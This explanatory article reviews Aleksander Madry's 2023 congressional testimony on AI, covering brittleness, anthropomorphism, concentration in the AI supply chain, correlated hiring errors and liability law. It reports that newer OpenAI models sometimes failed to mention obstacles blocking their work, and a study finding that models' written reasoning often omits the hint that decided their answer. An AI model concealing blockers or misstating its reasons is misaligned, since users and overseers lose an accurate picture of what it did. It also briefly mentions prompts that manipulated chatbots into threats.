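# Aleksander Madry's 2023 testimony to Congress on AI

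## The hearing and Madry's account of AI's risks

On 8 March 2023 Aleksander Madry (Mądry in the Polish spelling), a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), testified about artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had been public for a little over three months. Madry submitted a 14-page written statement, spoke for five minutes and then answered members' questions. He argued that AI would spread through the whole economy, that people would misjudge it because it talks like a person, and that a few companies would supply the models that everyone else builds on.

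### The witness and the room

Madry directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He studied why AI systems fail and how to build ones that keep working when their inputs change or somebody tampers with them. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* called him a leading expert on explainability, the study of why a system gives the answers it does.

House rules require witnesses to disclose federal money connected with the subject of a hearing. In his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, Madry (2023) listed five federal research grants from the previous three years, totaling about $4.9 million. The largest, $3,657,619, came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency for a project on "guaranteed robust" AI. The Air Force Research Laboratory had given $666,667, $450,000 and $28,654, and the National Science Foundation $100,000. He also declared $775,000 from Singapore for work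 on robustness and explainability. The American military was therefore funding much of his research on the unreliability of AI when he testified about that problem. Readers have reason to know about the grants but little reason to doubt him because of them, since agencies fund such work because the problem exists. The form has no question about research money from companies.

The subcommittee, which deals with cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, was holding its first hearing of the new Congress. Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, noted that the Senate had begun its own AI hearing four hours earlier. That hearing started at 10 a.m. with three other experts, according to the witness list in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

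Mace opened with a few minutes of uncontroversial remarks about ethics, transparency and the need for a legal framework to hold companies accountable, then revealed that ChatGPT had written all of them. The committee titled its press release *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023).

Three other witnesses testified alongside Madry, and the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), records their testimony. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and chair of the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, urged the United States to beat China. Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, asked for more federal investment in quantum computing, which he expected to improve AI. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation, answered no to the question in the hearing's title, "Are We Ready For a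 Tech Revolution?" The House Oversight Committee's hearing notice, *Advances in AI* (2023), lists her as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats chose her.

### Predicting the next word

In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Madry (2023) set out to explain why tools like ChatGPT had appeared only then, when the idea behind them was old and simple. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which takes a passage of text and produces a likely next word, meaning one that followed similar passages in its training text. Given "Once upon a time, in a land far far", the model produces "away". It answers questions the same way, producing "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

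The difference was scale. Madry said the training text for a system like ChatGPT was at least 160 times the size of Wikipedia. To learn from that much text, the model must be huge, with hundreds of billions of parameters, which he described as the "knobs" that training adjusts until the model fits the patterns in its data. This takes a great deal of hardware and time. No official figures existed, but Madry cited estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for developing and operating ChatGPT, and expected the next generation to cost much more. Schmidt told the subcommittee that building a very large model cost $100 million or $200 million. Neither man had financial accounts to support his estimate, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

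The explanation was a simplification even in 2023. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which is largely why it behaved like an assistant rather than like autocomplete. The omission did little harm to Madry's purpose, which was to show members that a simple rule, applied at enormous expense, had produced something that looked like conversation.

A company that has paid for such a model can let others build products on it. A model used this way is usually called a foundation model, though Madry mostly wrote "base model". His written example was GPT, the model underneath ChatGPT. At the hearing he spoke more loosely and named ChatGPT itself as one of the foundations. He thought the cost of building these models would determine the shape of the whole industry, because so few companies could afford it.

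### Four points in writing, three aloud

The written statement has four points:

1. AI systems, above all those that people can instruct in ordinary language, will become deeply integrated into the economy and society.
2. These systems bring both opportunities and risks, and policymakers must balance the two carefully and in advance.
3. For anyone regulating the new systems, thinking of AI as human is unhelpful and can mislead.
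4. The emerging AI supply chain, the network of organisations and components that together produce an AI product, creates problems of reliability and regulation, and it will decide who holds power in an economy that runs on AI.

In his oral testimony, Madry combined the first two points into one. He told members that AI had left the laboratory, that it was spreading because using it required no expertise, and that it carried dangers along with its benefits. The warning about human-like machines became his second point, and the supply chain became his third.

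Madry's spoken testimony dropped mostly teaching material from the written statement: next-word prediction, the comparison with Wikipedia, and the two ChatGPT blunders described below. It was also blunter ("The genie is out of the bottle"). At least one member still had the longer text in mind. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, later asked Madry to explain his fourth overarching point, and only the written statement has a fourth.

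### What could go wrong

Madry put reliability first in his written list of risks. He wrote that AI systems are brittle and distinguished two kinds of failure that researchers had studied for years in older systems. The first is distribution shift, in which a system performs worse as its inputs become less like its training data. The second is adversarial manipulation, in which someone deliberately words or alters an input to get the output they want.

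He then described how both problems appear in language models. When a question resembles nothing in the training data, a model may "hallucinate" a wholly inaccurate answer. It can also go wrong when a question looks too familiar. Asked which weighs more, a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. Madry thought it likely that the model had seen the original riddle, which compares equal weights, so often that it missed the word "two". Users had also already manipulated chatbots into declaring love and threatening harm by phrasing their prompts carefully. He considered these cases largely innocuous, but was more troubled that experts had little idea how extensive such weaknesses were.

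Madry's second example of a blunder shows that ChatGPT can give a wrong answer confidently. He reported that when asked how many countries begin with the letter V, it said there were none. When asked whether it was sure, it confirmed the answer, adding only that a new country might have formed since its training data ended in September 2021. Vanuatu, Venezuela and Vietnam all existed before then. The example does not fit neatly under either of his explanations, since country names are familiar material and the question is not based on a famous riddle.

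Both examples show how one chatbot behaved in early 2023, and Madry labelled the second as coming from the "current version". They are not evidence about the models of 2026, but the worry they illustrated does not depend on them. Madry told the hearing that the technology works most of the time, and that when it does not, "you might not realize".

OpenAI has since published a finding very close to that sentence. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two of the tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The accompanying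 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

Unlike the earlier model, which got an easy question wrong in the gold example, the newer ones can do long, skilled tasks but sometimes return incomplete work without noting what is missing. The person relying on the result is in much the same position, and perhaps a worse one, because a user used to good work has less reason to check it.

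The other risks on the written list are more conventional. Training data is full of offensive and one-sided material (Madry named the discussion site Reddit), and a model can repeat and amplify the bias in it, along with biases that its designers do not know they hold. Fluent text that is cheap to produce also helps swindlers and propagandists. Madry noted that by March 2023 people had used AI to defraud victims, fabricate intimate images of former partners and spread disinformation on a large scale. He expected misuse to grow as the tools became more convincing and easier to use.

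He did not conclude from this that development of the technology should stop. In the same statement, he was hopeful about tutors with infinite patience and tools that suggest which experiment to run or which material to design. He wrote that the risks were "manageable" because researchers had already identified and studied many of them. This is the weakest inference in the document, since researchers had been studying adversarial manipulation for about a decade and, by his own account, were only beginning to find ways to reduce it in language models.

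### "Pattern extractors"

Madry warned against treating AI as human for two reasons. First, when a program answers in good English, people wrongly assume that they know how it arrived at the answer, as they would with a colleague. Even experts could not explain why ChatGPT produced what it did. Second, lawmakers may assume that a policy written for people will work for machines. His example, which he gave only in writing, was the legal duty to explain a decision. A company might pretend to meet that duty by asking the chatbot to explain its decision.

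In both versions, Madry also worried that people who rely on such tools without checking them may lose the habit of analysis. He told Mace that he wondered whether children would learn to reason or simply trust ChatGPT's answers. As a remedy, he proposed in the written statement that helping users check what AI systems produce should be a central aim of policy, technology and education.

Madry called the machines "simply pattern extractors", which apply a simple principle at massive scale, to make them seem less human. The phrase is now a poor guide to what such systems can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found the proof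 working with Claude, Anthropic's model. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it.

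*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a roundup of the first reactions, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so one could credit the mathematician rather than the model. But the same report contrasted this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. "Pattern extractor" may still describe how such a system works, but a legislator in 2023 would have taken the phrase to describe a limit on what it could do as well.

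Madry qualified his slogan in a footnote, acknowledging that researchers at the forefront of the field disagreed over whether to call what ChatGPT does reasoning. Three months later, while on leave from MIT at OpenAI, he submitted a second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), to a Senate subcommittee. There he wrote that AI merely mimics reasoning, "at least as of now".

His practical advice does not depend on the phrase. Mathematicians accepted the proof because they had compared the formal statement with the real hypothesis, compiled the code themselves and run checkers independent of the model, not because Claude sounded convincing. He had asked for this kind of verification. It is easier in mathematics, though, because Lean can settle whether a proof is valid even when no human yet understands it. No comparable tool exists for checking a decision about whom to hire.

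### Terminators, social media and milliseconds

Schmidt told Mace that everyone pictures the Terminator films and that the industry was not working on such things, to which Mace replied, "Not yet." A few minutes later, she asked Madry whether people could develop AI that endangered humanity's existence, or whether that was just science fiction. Madry said it depended on what one counted as a catastrophic risk. He was not very worried about a "Terminator-style scenario", but he feared something "more mundane" and very corrosive, which he compared to social media.

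Madry said that AI already determines what people see on social media, using methods that are not transparent and pursuing goals that are not society's. He said companies were now developing generative models in a similar way, to maximise profit and adoption. When Mace suggested that this might lead to social media on steroids, he called the comparison very much justified and predicted that ChatGPT would become far more pervasive than social media had been. He wanted companies to accept responsibilities beyond profit, but did not want to stifle innovation.

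This answer to Mace's question is incomplete. Madry dismissed the scenario in the *Terminator* films, but an AI system could escape human control without resembling anything in them, and he offered no view or argument about that possibility. He did not address it in June either, when he mentioned existential risk to the Senate subcommittee as one of several subjects others had already discussed at length, then moved on to persuasion and fraud.

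Madry gave a darker answer to Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican who asked about potential risks in general. He began with unreliability, then described systems that absorb so much personal data that they "know us better than we do". He also discussed a scenario of Schmidt's in which North Korea attacks the United States, China stops the war, and the conflict lasts one millisecond. Schmidt had admitted that he could not see how anyone would build weapons reliable enough to trust at that speed. Madry said that he was "really worried" about this too, though less about the war than about the preparation for it, when something might go wrong while events moved too fast for human intuition to help. A machine could cause such harm without being hostile, simply by failing in the way Madry had spent his career studying, with no time for anyone to notice.

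## A few companies supplying the models that others build on

After describing failures of individual systems, Madry made a last point about what happens when thousands of products depend on the same few systems. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he warned that anyone who looked only at the technology, and not at how companies deploy it, would have "a major blindspot".

### From a foundation model to a hiring tool

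In the AI supply chain, upstream suppliers provide models, data and other inputs, and downstream companies build on them. Madry's written statement includes a diagram of a small example, with a foundation model at the top. Below it are three tools that rely on it, one for summarising text, one for turning speech into text and one for extracting key facts. At the bottom are the products people use, including a hiring tool, a podcast app and a personal assistant. The diagram also shows a tool built on another foundation model, so a single product may rely on several foundation models.

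An employer who wants software to screen applicants is at the bottom of this diagram. It will probably combine a few hiring models from different companies rather than build the software from scratch, and each of those models may use tools from other companies. One tool might transcribe a job interview, another might summarise the transcript, and the hiring product would then rate the applicant. The employer may not know which foundation model is several layers up.

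Madry argued that very few companies would make foundation models, because doing so takes rare skills and enormous capital. Building on a finished model is cheap, so he expected an "almost Cambrian explosion" of startups and new uses. Companies in many sectors would then depend on a handful of suppliers. When Kweisi Mfume asked him to explain the point, Madry described "very few critical important models on which a lot of the economy depends".

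As evidence, Madry cited more than 900 organisations already using OpenAI's models, in fields from education and manufacturing to health care and government. Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap had announced plans to do so in one week of February 2023. These figures show that building on a foundation model was easy and popular, but not that there were few suppliers, since one supplier can have 900 customers even in a crowded market. Eric Schmidt came closest to giving a count. He told the subcommittee that four or five American or British firms had extremely large language models, and added Baidu and Tsinghua University in China.

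### Shared failure

Madry's first worry about this structure was that one flaw could reach many products. If an error in data collection or training made a foundation model underrate applicants from one high school, every hiring tool that relied on the model would probably inherit the flaw, and graduates of that school would struggle to find any job. (He also used the hiring example to ask who would be liable for discrimination.) He saw a similar danger in finance, where institutions relying on one language model to manage assets might all act the same way at once.

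A qualified candidate is far more likely to be rejected by every employer when their hiring tools make the same errors than when the errors are independent. Suppose she applies to ten employers, and each employer's tool has a 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten tools make identical errors, it is 0.1. Among a million such candidates, identical errors would shut out about 100,000, while independent errors would almost certainly shut out nobody.

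In either case, the average candidate gets one wrongful rejection, and an employer who checked its own tool would find a 10% error rate. The employer could not tell from that check which kind of labour market it was in.

Real tools fall between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

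A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose both models for variety would have gained almost none.

The researchers then turned to hiring. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and the ratings fed a simulated labour market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently of one another, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. (If all 20 had used one model for the same job, they would have picked the same quarter, leaving out 75%.)

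Madry was therefore right about the danger, but his explanation was too narrow. Buying from different companies removes only part of the problem, because employers with different suppliers can still have the same failures.

An applicant who gets no interviews in this simulation has not necessarily been wrongly rejected, since some résumés may suit none of the jobs. Kim and colleagues also found that a shared model can help some applicants. In a second simulation, with a fixed number of jobs to fill, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because a few applicants received many offers and could choose among them. The graduates of Madry's high school would not benefit in this way, since they would not be among the applicants with many offers.

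### Sudden loss of service

Madry asked, but did not answer, what would happen downstream if an upstream model went "suddenly offline". ChatGPT went offline in a global outage on 3 September 2026. Chowdhury (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* that Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also had disruptions. Whatever the reason, a company that kept one of those services as a backup for ChatGPT may have found both disrupted on the same day.

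Such outages have so far been short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks user complaints, lists 22 incidents in the twelve months to that day. They averaged about an hour each and totaled 22 hours and 29 minutes, roughly a quarter of one percent of the year. These figures cover only the chatbot, and a hiring tool built on the underlying model could keep running while the chatbot is down, or fail while it works. An hour without a résumé screener is a nuisance, but Madry was predicting that AI would spread into places like hospitals and banks, where an hour without a model that runs part of the operation would be worse.

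A downstream company can also lose access to a working model because of a dispute between its supplier and someone else, as happened to American defence contractors in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company and the Pentagon then failed to agree on how the military could deploy Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

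Madry had told Congress that power in the AI supply chain, which he defined as control over "where, when, and how AI is used", would matter for national security. In this case, a supplier tried to exercise that control and its customer refused to accept it.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. It argued that both were arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

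On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. As of 14 October, Bot Mutiny had seen neither a government response nor a ruling on the petition.

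The dispute supports Madry's claim that whoever supplies a foundation model can try to dictate its use. It also shows a limit he did not mention, because the Pentagon, as a customer, has the legal power to exclude a supplier from a whole class of work. So far the Pentagon is winning in Washington. An ordinary employer who dislikes a supplier's terms can accept them or look elsewhere, and looking elsewhere helps less when there are few other suppliers.

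### Counting the suppliers

The most detailed attempt to find out is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026), which maps organisations and the ties between them, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of models or chips. Madry thanked Sarah Cen, the lead author, among others, for help with his written statement, so the study tests an argument she had a part in.

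The researchers began with 36 companies and laboratories that provide large models. For each one, they searched Google for deals and partnerships month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract the ties described in more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations left. They checked a random sample of 50 ties by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Four of the others had sources they could no longer check, and one listed an established deal as proposed.

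The results for ties between companies look lopsided:

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

The last column comes from a standard measure of market concentration. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each company's share of the ties, so four companies with a quarter each would score 4. The models network has 1,204 companies, but its ties are about as concentrated as if 28 companies had equal shares.

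That is concentrated, but 28 companies is more than the "very few players" Madry described in his testimony. The top 10% of the models network also includes about 120 companies. However, the study counts ties rather than money, so a trial project counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration.

They also conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join. Two of their measures support this: inequality between companies and the top tenth's share have both risen since the end of 2023. But they report that the equivalent number of equal companies has also trended upward, which indicates less concentration. Both trends can occur together, because if hundreds of small companies arrive with one or two ties each, inequality grows even while the group of leaders gets larger. The data fit Madry's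 forecast of an explosion downstream better than they fit a forecast of ever fewer suppliers.

The search method also affects the results. Every search was for one of the 36 starting organisations, so those 36 were bound to collect ties. A small company appears on the map mainly if it deals with one of them, and two small companies that deal only with each other will usually be missing. All 15 companies with the most ties, from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft down to Cohere and xAI, were among the 36. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the search method skews their rankings.

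When the researchers ranked organisations by how far upstream they were, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and other suppliers of chips and computing ranked highest. None of them was a starting point, so this finding runs against the bias and is more trustworthy. Madry's diagram puts the foundation model at the top, but in practice the chain continues upward to computing and hardware, which is its most concentrated part.

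The study looked for chokepoints by sorting the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with the same partners, then counting each organisation's ties to other clusters. In the models network, OpenAI had 213 of these ties, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. In computing, NVIDIA had 165 and its nearest rival, AMD, had 48. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a well-connected supplier is a chokepoint only if its customers cannot easily replace it.

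Some dependencies are hard to see from outside. In one example from the data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Users of a product built this way would have little reason to suspect that OpenAI was involved.

### Open weights and second suppliers

Schmidt partly made the best objection to Madry's argument at the hearing. He told Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, that training a model is very expensive, but that "you can take the trained information and put it on a laptop". Schmidt was worried about terrorists, but the same fact helps an employer that is worried about its supplier. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, others can run and adapt this open-weight model themselves. The developer cannot switch off their copies and can do little to police how they are used.

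For *Monocultural Biases*, a study of hiring published in September 2026, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona found suitable open-weight models from ten providers, including IBM, Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Mistral. The models all date from 2025 or later, and each runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Madry's prediction that very few companies would be able to compete has turned out to be wrong for models of this size.

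Madry's claim has held up better for the largest models, as IBM's behaviour suggests. IBM publishes the open-weight Granite models, but Cen and colleagues record that in August 2026 it was building OpenAI's GPT-5.6 into the platform its consultants use. A company that can train its own models may still want another company's for harder work.

Open weights do not prevent shared failure either. Bone and colleagues gave each of their ten models a job vacancy and two applicants and had it choose one to call back, across 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called him or her back less than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The share was 5.6% for versions trained only to predict text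 and 17.3% for the finished versions, which developers had trained further to be useful assistants.

Most of the increase is innocent, because the finished models were better at judging qualifications and so agreed more often about which candidate was weaker. But they also shared a bias against older applicants, excluding 20.1% of those over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. In eight of the ten models, the further training had shifted the choice against older people. The applicants were short artificial profiles, not full résumés, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real hiring. The pattern is still the one Madry feared, though it involves age rather than an applicant's high school, and it appeared across ten separate suppliers.

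Buyers can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier, which has become easier. OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud service as well as Microsoft's, and Cen and colleagues quote an April 2026 article that calls its partnership with Microsoft "transactional, not exclusive". A second supplier gives a buyer some bargaining power and an alternative if the first one cuts it off. It is less reliable protection in an outage like the one in September 2026, and it helps least with shared errors, as the simulation of employers with randomly chosen models showed.

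The largest buyers can also reduce their dependence on these suppliers. In October 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that both companies were trying to rely less on other firms' AI. They can do this because they train their own models, whereas the employer at the bottom of Madry's diagram has to choose among models made by others.

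## Who is responsible when AI systems are layered

In his written statement, Madry described an employer whose AI hiring policy relies on models made by others. He asked what should happen if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, found that policy discriminatory. Should the employer take the blame and fix the problem, or should the company that sold the hiring tool, the curator of the data behind it, or the developer of the foundation model? He also asked whether everyone in the chain should have to meet specifications or disclose how they designed their part. He didn't answer either question, but told policymakers that they would probably have to do so soon.

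### Careful suppliers, faulty product

Madry warned that a layered system may fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care". A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and a person suing for negligence must show that someone breached it. For example, the curator might document the data properly, the developer might test its model on a wide range of tasks, the vendor might test its hiring tool, and the employer might follow the instructions. If the bias appears only when the parts run together, a rejected applicant may be unable to show that any of them was careless.

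He thought AI was more prone to this than ordinary software, which companies routinely build in many layers. An ordinary component has a specification. For example, a sorting function puts any list in order, whatever program uses it. Madry gave three reasons for the difference. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves. Their data may overlap, or their errors may be correlated, without anyone noticing. And AI systems come without performance guarantees backed by reliable testing and auditing. The difference is one of degree, since layered ordinary software also breaks, but engineers can usually trace a crash to one component.

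### Three parts, each right 95% of the time

The hiring product described earlier transcribes an interview, summarises the transcript and scores the summary. Suppose separate auditors find each component right 95% of the time, and the final score is right only if all three components are. If their errors are independent, the product is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of the time. About 143 of every 1,000 applicants would get a wrong score, even though no auditor found an error rate above 5%.

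The product's exact accuracy depends on how the errors overlap. If all three components fail on the same applicants, the product is right 95% of the time. If no two fail on the same applicant, the error rates add up to 15% and the product is right 85% of the time. Nobody can tell which case applies by auditing one component at a time.

Overlapping errors therefore help in this product, which complicates Madry's point about hidden correlations. But they do harm when a company buys one component to check another. Two components that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong in only 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% of cases if their errors are identical, in which case the check catches nothing.

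The 85% floor also assumes that the components work as well together as they did in their audits. Suppose the auditor tested the summariser on transcripts typed by people, and its accuracy falls to 85% on the transcription tool's output, which has the right words but no punctuation. If errors are independent, the product is right 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 76.7% of the time. An employer who relied on the three audits would be misled even though each was accurate. Somebody has to test the assembled product on the inputs it will get in use, and test it again whenever a supplier changes a component.

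### Turning the argument into research

Madry later helped develop these claims formally. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with five others, represents the chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or dataset, and each arrow runs from a component to another that depends on it. A hiring tool's parents are the components it uses directly, and its ancestors also include everything further upstream.

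The graph gives precise meanings to some of Madry's phrases. A chain is non-modular if different combinations of upstream parts could have produced the same final behaviour, so that nobody can trace a faulty product back to the part at fault. Hopkins and colleagues compare this to soup, as opposed to Lego. Hidden interactions are links between parts too far upstream for the company at the bottom to see. For example, a vendor might fine-tune a model without knowing that the data came from the dataset used to train the original model. Control is dispersed when a company cannot reverse an upstream change by altering its own component. These are definitions rather than findings, and the paper's evidence comes from two case studies.

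For one of them, the researchers tested whether a developer's choices limit what companies downstream can do. They used photographs of birds, a common stand-in for a fairness problem. A model had to tell land birds from water birds without favouring either kind of background. The background represented an applicant's race or sex. The researchers trained base models with penalties of varying strength for treating the backgrounds differently. They then retrained the last layer of each on new photographs, again with varying penalties. With three definitions of fairness and 20 repetitions, they trained more than 10,000 models.

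A stronger penalty upstream worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness downstream. The definition of fairness used upstream also mattered more than the one used downstream. Retraining could undo the original model's fairness, but only by reducing accuracy or compromising the downstream developer's own fairness goal. A developer who tried to be fair could thus make fairness harder for its customers, which is close to the kind of failure Madry described, where no one is careless. The evidence is narrow, though. It comes from one image dataset and one small type of model, and retraining was confined to the last layer, which leaves a downstream developer little room to change anything. A company that retrained the whole model might escape more of these limits.

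### The duty to explain a decision

The law sometimes requires decision-makers to give reasons, as when American lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected. Madry did not think a chatbot could explain its own decisions, given that even experts cannot explain its answers. Its explanation is more text from the same process, and it may be convincing without describing what led to the decision.

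Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

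Both models date from early 2025 and the researchers planted the hints, so the percentages may not apply to a hiring tool in 2026. But the experiment confirms that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer, and Madry's argument depends only on this. People misreport their reasons too, and the law accepts their explanations anyway, but a court can at least question a manager under oath.

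Testing the model's behaviour is safer than relying on its own account. An investigator slightly changes an applicant's details, runs the model again and records the new score. After many repetitions, the investigator can estimate how much each detail affected the score for similar applicants. Hopkins and colleagues examined these explanations, called local linear explanations, in their other case study.

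They assumed that a company can test its own component but must rely on its suppliers to explain theirs. The company combines the explanations with the chain rule from calculus. If a year of experience adds 2 points to an upstream score, and each of those points adds 3 to the final score, the year adds 6. But each explanation is an estimate, and combining them compounds the errors. For a straight chain of *d* components, Hopkins and colleagues proved that

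expected squared error at the bottom ≤ C^(d−1) × expected squared error at the top + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

where C and K are constants that depend on, among other things, how noisy the estimates are and how strongly each component responds to its inputs. If C were 2, a chain of four components could multiply the top component's error by eight, before counting the added term. The error grows exponentially only if C is greater than 1, and the theorem does not supply its value for any real product.

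The researchers then built artificial chains from small neural networks. For 100 inputs in each of 50 runs, they compared the combined explanation with one computed from the whole system at once. The two explanations differed more as the chains became longer or wider. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have to change more to reverse a rejection. The simulation supports the trend, but because its data were synthetic, with 12 features per applicant, it cannot establish how large the effect is in real hiring.

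A company could avoid the problem by testing the whole product directly. A single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues assumed that companies would not pay for these unless they had to. Legislators who want accurate explanations could require companies to pay for this testing.

### Mobley v. Workday

A court has begun to answer part of Madry's question. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, about two weeks before Madry testified. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that federal discrimination laws do not cover it because it only sells software.

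Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleges, its customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. She had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor was not an agent, nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that Congress had already closed this gap, so there was no need to wait for a new law.

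In that example the vendor acts deliberately, but in Madry's nobody does. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is necessary for the job, but having taken care is not a sufficient defense by itself. In hiring, American law therefore already covers much of the case that worried Madry.

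The court's reasoning in Mobley v. Workday may not extend to the companies at the top of the AI supply chain. Law and the Workplace (2024) notes that the court contrasted Workday's tools with spreadsheet software, whose makers have no delegated role in hiring. The developer of a general-purpose model seems more like the spreadsheet maker, since no employer has asked it to reject anyone. Mobley has sued only Workday, so the case will not settle whether a foundation model's developer or a data curator could be liable.

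The EEOC supported Mobley's theory in an April 2024 brief, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). A year later President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so a finding like the one Madry imagined is now more likely to come from a private lawsuit.

In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for that step as low. In June 2026 she ruled that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a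 claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in a work history, to proceed. Workday says the claims are false and its tools consider only job qualifications.

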